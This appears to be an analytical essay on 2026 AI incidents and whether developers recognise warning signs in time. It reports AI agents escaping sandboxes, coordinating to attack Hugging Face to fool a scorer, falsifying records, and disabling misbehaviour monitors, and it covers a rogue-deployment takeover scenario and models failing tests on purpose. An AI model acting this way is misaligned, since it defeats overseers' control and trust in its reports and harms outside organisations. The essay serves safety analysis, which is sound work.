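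Chain-of-thought monitoring might have been more useful. OpenAI was already using it to look for misbehaviour in its internal coding agents, but had paid much less attention to research experiments. By the August report, it had extended the monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models. The company says this newer system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

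That may well be true, but OpenAI improved its methods after it knew what to look for, and it has not published how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same period. A day's warning also helps only if somebody interprets it correctly, and the alert on 27 June had already given OpenAI two weeks' warning.

A change to OpenAI's rules may matter more. The company now expects staff to pause whatever caused a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to justify that decision.

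### What the outside investigators found

On 7 and 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

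The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI writes that they were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks, but the investigators found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read the published paper about ExploitGym, though, and believed that the scorer would check how they had got the flag and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

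Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and the investigators found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. These entries were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer rather than human readers. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI gave them, and could not rule out that they had missed more careful ones.

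The inquiry had serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they would cover, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the events of May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves.

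The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make explicit that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them, though they saw no sign of this.

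The figures for scale are more reliable than the accounts of the agents' motives. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the transcripts they held covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Motives are harder to check because the evidence is the agents' chains of thought, and another model chose most of the passages that people read.

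Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, has since written that she began with a fundamentally incorrect idea of what had happened. OpenAI had already announced the incident, but she got five things wrong:

- She expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or one agent and its helpers.
- She had read that agents were leaving each other notes, and thought that this was a garbled account of something harmless.
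- She assumed that they wanted to steal the answers.
- She did not expect agents to make sacrifices for one another.
- She had never seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up their misbehaviour. The team discovered these efforts on its second-to-last day.

Cotra works for an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, so her surprise suggests that the responders on 27 June could have misread what they saw without being negligent. They had one advantage over her, though, since they had found the message board themselves. The inquiry made one of its main findings, about the records, on the fifth of its six days, so a longer inquiry might well have found more.

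### Other discoveries that came late

OpenAI was not the only developer to find out late. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists most of the other cases that companies, governments and researchers had made public by late October.

| Developer | What its model did | When | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacked three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July |
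| Google | Hacked three companies during a test | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | Got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| Anthropic | Sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder | 18 July | 9 October |
| Anthropic | Invented identities to press a person into approving malware | Summer | 23 October |

These dates show how long the public waited, which may be much longer than the developer took to find out. Google confirmed its case only after *The Wall Street Journal* made inquiries, and it could have known for months. Both delays are known for the Medicare portal intrusion. OpenAI learned of it in August, between six and eleven weeks after it happened. The public heard about it on 24 September from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

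Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each breach happened in a single run, about one run in 47,000 contained a breach, and someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 98 per cent chance of seeing none of them. The evidence had been in the company's records since April, but finding it took a deliberate search.

Some of these cases are connected. The security start-up Irregular ran the tests in which Google's model hacked three companies and a Meta model hacked another. Irregular attributed the Meta case, which Meta disclosed on 5 August, to the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had reported a week earlier. Several developers had relied on Irregular, so a single mistake could affect them all.

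Outsiders made some of the discoveries. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it had found no evidence of a compromise. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Three days later Transluce reported similar attempts on Canada's national archives, on 28 May and 9 June, but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

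OpenAI has continued to search its logs. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). California sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company itself reported these cases, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give the state details of all the incidents it knows about, so outsiders cannot judge how serious most of them were.

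### Poor security or poor understanding

The Associated Press notes that critics of the industry blame many of these incidents on security lapses. There is a good deal of evidence for this in OpenAI's case. The company gave its agents a shared login to a server with serious flaws, and it did not use its best monitoring on an experiment that needed it. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, five people told Reuters that concerns about weak security had reached OpenAI's executives and board. One of the concerns was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

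This reading, in which OpenAI built a leaky test environment, found the leak, stopped it and published the details, is only half right about who found and stopped the attacks. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, shut the agents out and was the first to announce it. OpenAI found and stopped the later attack on itself. It deserves credit for publishing the details, since its report includes facts that embarrass it, such as the decision of 27 June.

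California's complaint is harsher. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. If he is right, OpenAI understood the risk and went ahead anyway, and a better understanding of its models would have changed little.

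No court has ruled on these claims, and the complaint is written to win a case. It mentions attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, for example. If this refers to the Medicare portal, the Australian government gives a milder account, in which the portal held only aggregate figures and nobody's personal information was accessed. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs that its agents had escaped. Neither word fits 27 June well, since staff investigated the alert and then misjudged it.

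In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objects that the state has singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair defence against the charge of unusual carelessness, but it also suggests that several of the best-informed AI companies made similar mistakes.

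The restart on 7 July is the best evidence that OpenAI had misunderstood its agents as well as its server. The flaw in the software had been fixed, but the agents found another way out almost at once. If OpenAI had understood that hundreds of agents might cooperate to escape, it would not have expected a repaired server to hold them.

OpenAI also learned only afterwards what its training had encouraged. When the tools an agent was supposed to use did not work, it sometimes looked around for another way to finish the task, and training rewarded it if this succeeded. The behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Over part of the model's training, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level while the more serious kind rose sharply, so a count of all cases would not have shown the increase.

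Better security could still have prevented the breach. If OpenAI had cut every connection between the agents and the outside world, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, however badly the company misunderstood them. Understanding them correctly on 27 June could also have prevented the breach, despite the leaky server. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why staff who had seen them get out let them carry on, or why the company thought ten days later that it was safe to start again.

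The case therefore strongly supports premise 3 of the argument about the first builders, that an organisation can have a warning and not act on it. It gives much weaker support to premise 1, that tests can understate what a system can do, since OpenAI was running ExploitGym because it expected its models to be good at hacking. The company had weeks to act before the breach but only hours once it had begun.

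OpenAI has since tightened its research systems and agreed to give outside assessors access to its models, the latter according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But CNA reports that in early October two OpenAI agents switched off or weakened tools for detecting misbehaviour, and that the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The agents were doing ordinary coding jobs inside the company, so the special conditions of a hacking test cannot explain their behaviour.

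## Whether warnings would come early enough and be acted on

A warning comes early enough if people can understand it and stop the danger before the harm becomes irreversible. Let L be the recognition lag, R the time from understanding the danger to a response that works, and H the time from the first available sign to irreversible harm. The developer succeeds if:

L + R < H

The breach of Hugging Face, though not a catastrophe, shows how the condition works. An OpenAI agent first tried to get out of its sandbox 64 days before the breach began, and 72 days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened. The warning came early enough, but OpenAI took too long to recognise it. The time needed to respond, R, is easy to underestimate because it includes failed attempts. OpenAI's responders acted quickly on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet three days later.

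### What shortens each side

OpenAI has since set itself a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An hour would be fast enough to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the agents took hours to spread from the first machine.

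The deadlines help only if a monitor detects the danger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws they found that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

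H gets shorter as agents become more capable, work in larger groups and start with more access. Internal deployment can give a new model that access before anyone outside the company knows it exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders seeing it. Its 22 authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper adds that people who do less of the research themselves may lose the expertise to spot problems, which would lengthen L as H shrinks.

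Outsiders sometimes have to guess when a developer's staff began using a new model. An OpenAI chart shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from about $150 a day in early July to roughly $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, staff had the model about a month before the public did, and got it within days of OpenAI learning what its previous agents had done.

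Using a model internally can also provide an earlier warning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group of staff used a model trained for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered who had attacked Hugging Face.

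### How far AI moves during a lag

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' behaviour 54 days before the alert on 19 July. If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* days, then over a lag of L days it grows by a factor of:

2^(L/*d*)

In January 2026 METR estimated that the length of task models can complete had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time have been closer to four months. Over a 54-day lag, task length would grow by about 52 per cent at the faster rate and 37 per cent at the slower one. If the best model could finish a ten-hour task when the lag began, the best model at the end could finish a task of about 14 or 15 hours.

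These increases of 37 or 52 per cent don't measure the increase in danger, which also depends on a model's dispositions and access, and on which abilities improve. An increase from 10 hours to 14 matters little if the dangerous tasks take 3 hours or 300, but a great deal if one of them takes 12. Capability also rises in steps, as a company finishes each new model, so a lag of 54 days could include a whole new generation or none.

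A measure that doubles every four months would grow more than a hundredfold during a lag as long as Chernobyl's, which was almost two and a half years. At the current pace, a developer with a lag of several weeks understands a system slightly weaker than its latest one, which is uncomfortable but probably not fatal. The same lag would be much worse if the pace increased.

### The comparison with Fermi's reactor

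Yudkowsky thinks AI progress could speed up very suddenly. He compares AI that improves AI with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, some of the neutrons released when a nucleus splits escape or get absorbed, and the others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one.

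| Multiplication factor | What remains of 1 million neutrons after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | About 43 |
| 0.999 | About 370,000 |
| 1 | 1 million |
| 1.001 | About 2.7 million |
| 1.01 | About 21 billion |

A nuclear pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 is almost identical to one with a factor of 1.001, but the chain reaction fades in the first and grows in the second until something stops it. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky argues that AI research could cross a similar threshold. Progress depends on human researchers while each improvement to an AI leads, on average, to slightly less than one further improvement. If that average rose slightly above one, the improvements could keep multiplying on their own, even though the AI itself had changed very little.

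The comparison is also somewhat reassuring, because a pile shows warning signs before its reaction can sustain itself. If the factor *k* is below 1, each stray neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons on average. That is 10 at a factor of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added layers to the pile, so they could predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining, and they had control rods ready.

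The reaction was also slow enough for Fermi's team to control, because a small share of the neutrons come out seconds after an atom splits. Without this delay, the reaction would have doubled about every second, too fast for a person to control by moving a rod by hand. Fermi was safe because he had this time to react and because he knew from theory what to measure. Yudkowsky worries that AI developers have neither advantage.

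### The case for gradual progress

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a 2008 online debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which develops tools that help it make better tools. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

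Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Rivals can also copy leaked insights, so one team is unlikely to get far ahead.

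Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's results did not feed back into his team strongly enough. A mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't make the engineer cleverer, whereas an AI that is better at AI research could build an even better one.

Developers in 2026 may also be able to replace much of Hanson's community with AI systems. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI systems do research as well as experts and cost no more to run than today's, a single developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Hanson could answer that millions of copies of one model are likely to have the same ideas, and Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as one reason that each extra researcher adds less than the last.

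Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made another argument for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at this, and people will already be using the weaker one. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. On this view, weaker systems will be widely used and will fail visibly before anyone builds one strong enough to cause a catastrophe.

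Gradual change in this sense can still be very fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy usually grows. On Christiano's view there would be a warning, but institutions might have less time to respond than they are used to.

The incidents of 2026 fit his view fairly well, because less serious failures did come before the breach of Hugging Face. But one of them shows that weaker systems can fail first without anyone learning from it in time. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that considers loss of control of AI the world's most pressing problem, describes how OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. They turned it into a message board, where they shared answers to their tasks and ways to get out of their sandboxes. The evidence was public,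 but independent researchers did not publish it until 4 September, eight weeks after the Hugging Face breach began.

### Whether AI research already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much an improvement in AI speeds up the next one if the company adds no more staff or computing power. This is something like the multiplication factor in a nuclear pile. If the feedback is above 1, progress keeps accelerating by itself, and at exactly 1, it continues at a steady rate. Below 1, progress slows but doesn't die out as a reaction in a pile would. In practice, companies keep adding staff and computing power.

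Their estimate of the strength has three parts, which they multiply together:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They put this at about 1.
2. How much one more point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities adds to research effort. This is the part they know least about.
3. How much better algorithms raise the score on the index. They put this at about 6.5.

The product exceeds 1 only if the second part is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each new point on the index would therefore have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

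Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual strength of the feedback by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, each point raises productivity by about 9 per cent (1.09^16 ≈ 4), and the strength of the feedback would be roughly 0.6. The true figure is probably lower, because the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

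But the effect could have increased recently without the average showing it. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, it would have averaged 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that this happened, but they think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them call their estimates "very loose" and a first draft.

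Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI research has not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. They then consider a scenario in which AI does all the research. If past returns to research effort continued and nothing else slowed it down, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

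At that speed, a 54-day lag would cover as much progress as 540 days do now. A measure that currently doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold during the lag. Governments would struggle to respond at all. After the breach of Hugging Face, 30 Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August. One of them, Greg Casar, called the reply insufficient and set a deadline for full answers of 15 September, five weeks after the original questions.

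Several things could prevent such a speed-up. Ideas may become harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more. Long training runs could slow the process enough for people to intervene, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. But developers can also improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch, so this delay may not last. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. If experiments must grow in proportion to the models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

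Others are more confident that an intelligence explosion is near. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November update from the AI Futures Project titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. OpenAI also treats this as a practical possibility. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is the company's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development.

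The evidence so far suggests that AI research is not yet self-sustaining. It is much less reassuring about the next year or two, because nobody knows the second part of the calculation well. The companies could measure it better than anyone else, so people inside a developer might be able to predict a sudden change that would surprise everyone outside.

### Whether anyone would heed a warning shot

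A clear warning only helps if people respond to it. In *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, August 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would. They think alarming behaviour will tend to appear first in weak systems, occasionally and in artificial tests, where it is easy to dismiss. They also don't expect harm to grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

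They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster, because the AI that causes it will almost certainly be weaker than the kind they fear most. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the real problem was bad people, and that the companies needed to build better AI quickly for defence.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as evidence of how governments respond to shocks. Researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a leak should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but such research largely continued. They allow that a shock can lead to a drastic response if influential people already want one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq,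 which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts when Apollo 1 caught fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and change the design. An AI company can't trace bad behaviour to a part in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares say it instead retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

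The Hugging Face incident drew a much stronger response than the indifference described earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so journalists recognised it as a warning at once. By 28 July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, had signed an open letter asking the US government to build the tools to slow down automated AI development. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. In a September poll, half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race.

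But most of these responses were only statements. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. In late August, over 100 companies called for collective action against cyberattacks that use AI, but they made no binding commitments. Their call also addressed only part of the problem, since better defences would not make AI agents obey their own developers. This focus on defence is close to the wrong lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted people would draw.

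OpenAI used the incident to design the hacking test that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about half the time and Astra never failed. This is an example of a warning shot making the next model better. But Astra still sometimes attacked targets outside its exercise in AISI's simulation, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect if retraining makes bad behaviour rarer without removing its cause.

### Cotra's forecast

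The next warning may also be harder to see. In late August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had helped METR investigate the breach, predicted that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge. This was her own view, not METR's.

Some readers thought she was predicting that AI would take over the world in six months, but she was only predicting the first step. The later steps in her scenario would take longer:

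1. The hidden agents weaken the systems that are supposed to find them.
2. The company trains more capable models, and the agents recruit them.
3. The company hands more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively control it and the development of its next models.
4. Governments and armies have come to depend on those models, so the agents can seize power.

In this scenario, developers would not recognise the danger until it was too late. Cotra points out that the agents in July made little effort to hide from human investigators and could easily have tried harder, so she is unsure that people will get another warning as clear as this one.

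Her forecast rests on only two points, which are weak evidence of a trend. The best-known cases of cheating six months earlier involved single agents that edited their tests or found the answers, while in July more than a thousand agents worked together. If the next six months bring a similar jump, a rogue deployment becomes plausible. One reader asked why OpenAI had not simply disconnected the machines from the internet. That would help against agents that need the outside world, but a rogue deployment could operate inside the company's own systems, where staff want agents to have access.

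OpenAI has tested its defences against something similar by having teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is some evidence against Cotra's forecast for current agents, but weaker evidence about the models that will exist when her six months end in early 2027. It also doesn't rule out a route that would take more effort to exploit.

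### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times after the breach.

| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet | Right after the incident | Resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | Resumed |
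| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Training of the most capable models | From about 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and held back the largest run to gather more evidence that its models were aligned. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI launched Astra six days after the largest run restarted.

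The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company recognised the problem much faster than it had in the summer, contained it, and found weaknesses during the 11 days that followed. It restarted with internet access barred, but within days two of its agents had switched off or weakened tools for detecting misbehaviour, so the pause had not solved the underlying problem.

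*The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best example of a developer giving up a product because of what it learned about the model's dispositions. But customers had a more advanced model by November. InfoCity reports that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. These measures would help contain a model that oversteps its limits but would not necessarily stop it from trying.

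Anthropic also acted, saying in a post of 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Yet in February, before any of these incidents became public, it had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier version included a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. The new version dropped this promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

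There is a reasonable case for the change, because if a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may build the most dangerous system first. Employees used similar reasoning in their July letter when they asked the government for ways to slow down the whole industry. But a company in a close race will seldom have a significant lead, so Anthropic has given up its promise in the situation where it is most likely to need one.

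Both companies have shown that they will stop work for days or weeks after recognising an incident. If capability doubles every four months, an 11-day pause means forgoing about 7 per cent growth. A more serious warning might require a company to stop for a year while its rivals carried on, and neither has yet faced that decision.

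## What evidence would show that a developer misjudges its system

To show that a developer misjudged its model, someone has to compare what the developer believed with what turned out to be true. The developer must first write down what it believes and why, in enough detail for other people to check. Asking its staff how sure they are will not reveal the mistake, because a developer that misjudges its model is usually confident about it.

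### Safety cases

A safety case has three parts. The claim states what the system will not do in a particular setting. For example, a model working inside the company will not switch off the programs that monitor it. The evidence might be the results of 2,000 test runs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example why the test network is similar enough to the real one. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that the argument must be defensible and specific to its context, so a case for one setting doesn't carry over to another.

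Other hazardous industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring operators to show a regulator why each platform was safe, rather than only follow a list of rules. Six British industries use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

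The operator writes the safety case because it knows the plant best, so the case can contain the operator's own misjudgements. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, and that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for over thirty years. He wanted "risk cases" instead, so that people would look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend using both kinds of case for AI. Outside experts would write the risk case against the model, and a regulator would hear both sides.

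Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments in a safety case into four types, and illustrate them with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is a baby. The AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with no restrictions.
- Control: the robber is in jail. The system might be able to cause a catastrophe if it were free, but its sandbox and monitors prevent it.
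- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal. The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves well.
- Deference: the head of the security firm says that the diamond is secure. An AI adviser with better judgement than people vouches for the system.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers' safety arguments to shift from inability to control and then to trustworthiness as models became more capable, and that is roughly what has happened. In 2024 they could still write that AI systems seemed utterly incapable of escaping to an unmonitored server. Now that Astra has reached the Critical level, OpenAI can no longer argue that its models are incapable of dangerous hacking. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring while it trains a model (control), and more on the model's alignment once staff and customers use it (trustworthiness).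 Clymer and colleagues thought that a cautious argument from trustworthiness for an advanced system would probably need fundamental advances in research.

### Where an argument from inability breaks

Arguments from inability are the easiest to test, and developers still need them for dangerous abilities that their models do not yet have. Suppose a developer claims that its model could not copy itself to computers outside the company and keep running there. The developer has a red team, a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The left column adapts the steps that Clymer and colleagues set out for such arguments.

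| Step in the argument | How an unrecognised ability would break it |
|---|---|
| The red team lists the ways in which the model could copy itself out. | The model uses a way that nobody listed, such as sending its weights out in small pieces through a channel for software updates. |
| The red team designs test tasks that the model would have to master first. | The model cannot pass an identity check to rent a server, which is one of the tasks, but it can take over somebody else's server. |
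| The model fails the tasks, even after fine-tuning on examples of people doing them. | The model fails on purpose. |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the model has. | The model can do the task by a method unlike the human one, so the examples don't bring it out. |
| The model will still be unable to do the tasks while it is in use. | It learns what it was missing from weeks of work on the company's systems, or somebody gives it a better harness. |
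| The red team is about as good at finding ways to cause the harm as the users and the model are. | The model is a better hacker than the red team. |

The argument needs all six steps. If each had a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument would have a 74 per cent chance of being sound. If a step is wrong, nobody should rely on the developer's estimate of the risk, although the model won't necessarily escape. The same was true of the risk estimates based on the flawed physics calculations that Ord and his co-authors studied.

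A developer can build in a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of each task. If the model fails even those, a modest mistake about its abilities will not matter. Clymer and colleagues consider this argument very strong for a weak model like GPT-2, but they doubt that anyone could make it for a system able to do half of all office work, because such a system would probably already have some of the dangerous abilities.

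Only one of the six steps is simply a test result. The others depend on how well the developer's staff can imagine attacks, design tasks and train the model to do its best. More results from the same tests would not show whether the staff are good at this, so a safety case also needs evidence about the people who wrote it.

### Predictions recorded before the test

The simplest way to test a developer's understanding of its system is to have it predict the system's test scores. Before each test, the staff write down a range that they are 90 per cent sure will contain the score, and give it to somebody outside the company so that nobody can change it later.

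If a developer is right to be 90 per cent confident in the ranges it predicts for its model's scores, about 18 of 20 results will fall inside them. If only 13 do, the developer is almost certainly overconfident, because ranges that really had a 90 per cent chance of being right would do that badly only about once in 400 times. If the model scored above the range in six of the seven misses, the developer tends to underestimate its model, which is the dangerous kind of error in a test of hacking.

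The calculation assumes that the results are independent, and they may not be. If a new model is better at planning than its developer thinks, it will beat the forecast on every test that involves planning, and seven misses may come from a single mistake. The developer has still misjudged the model, but an outsider should not conclude that the developer will misjudge the next one. Twenty predictions spread over several models would be better evidence of the developer's judgement than twenty about a single model.

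A developer could also get a perfect record by predicting that every score will be between 0 and 100. Statisticians prevent this with a score that penalises wide ranges as well as wrong ones. For a 90 per cent range, it is:

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

A lower score is better. A developer that predicts 40 to 60 and gets a result of 55 scores 20, the width of its range. One that predicts 0 to 100 scores 100 whatever the result. One that predicts 40 to 60 and gets 70 scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220, because each of the 10 points by which it missed adds 20, so a confident wrong prediction scores worse than an admission of ignorance.

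The same method works for predictions about behaviour. Before OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, its staff could have written down how likely they thought the agents were to reach the internet again within a week. The agents did so in less than two days. One low estimate would not have proved much, but a company that recorded an estimate before every restart would soon have enough estimates to compare with the results.

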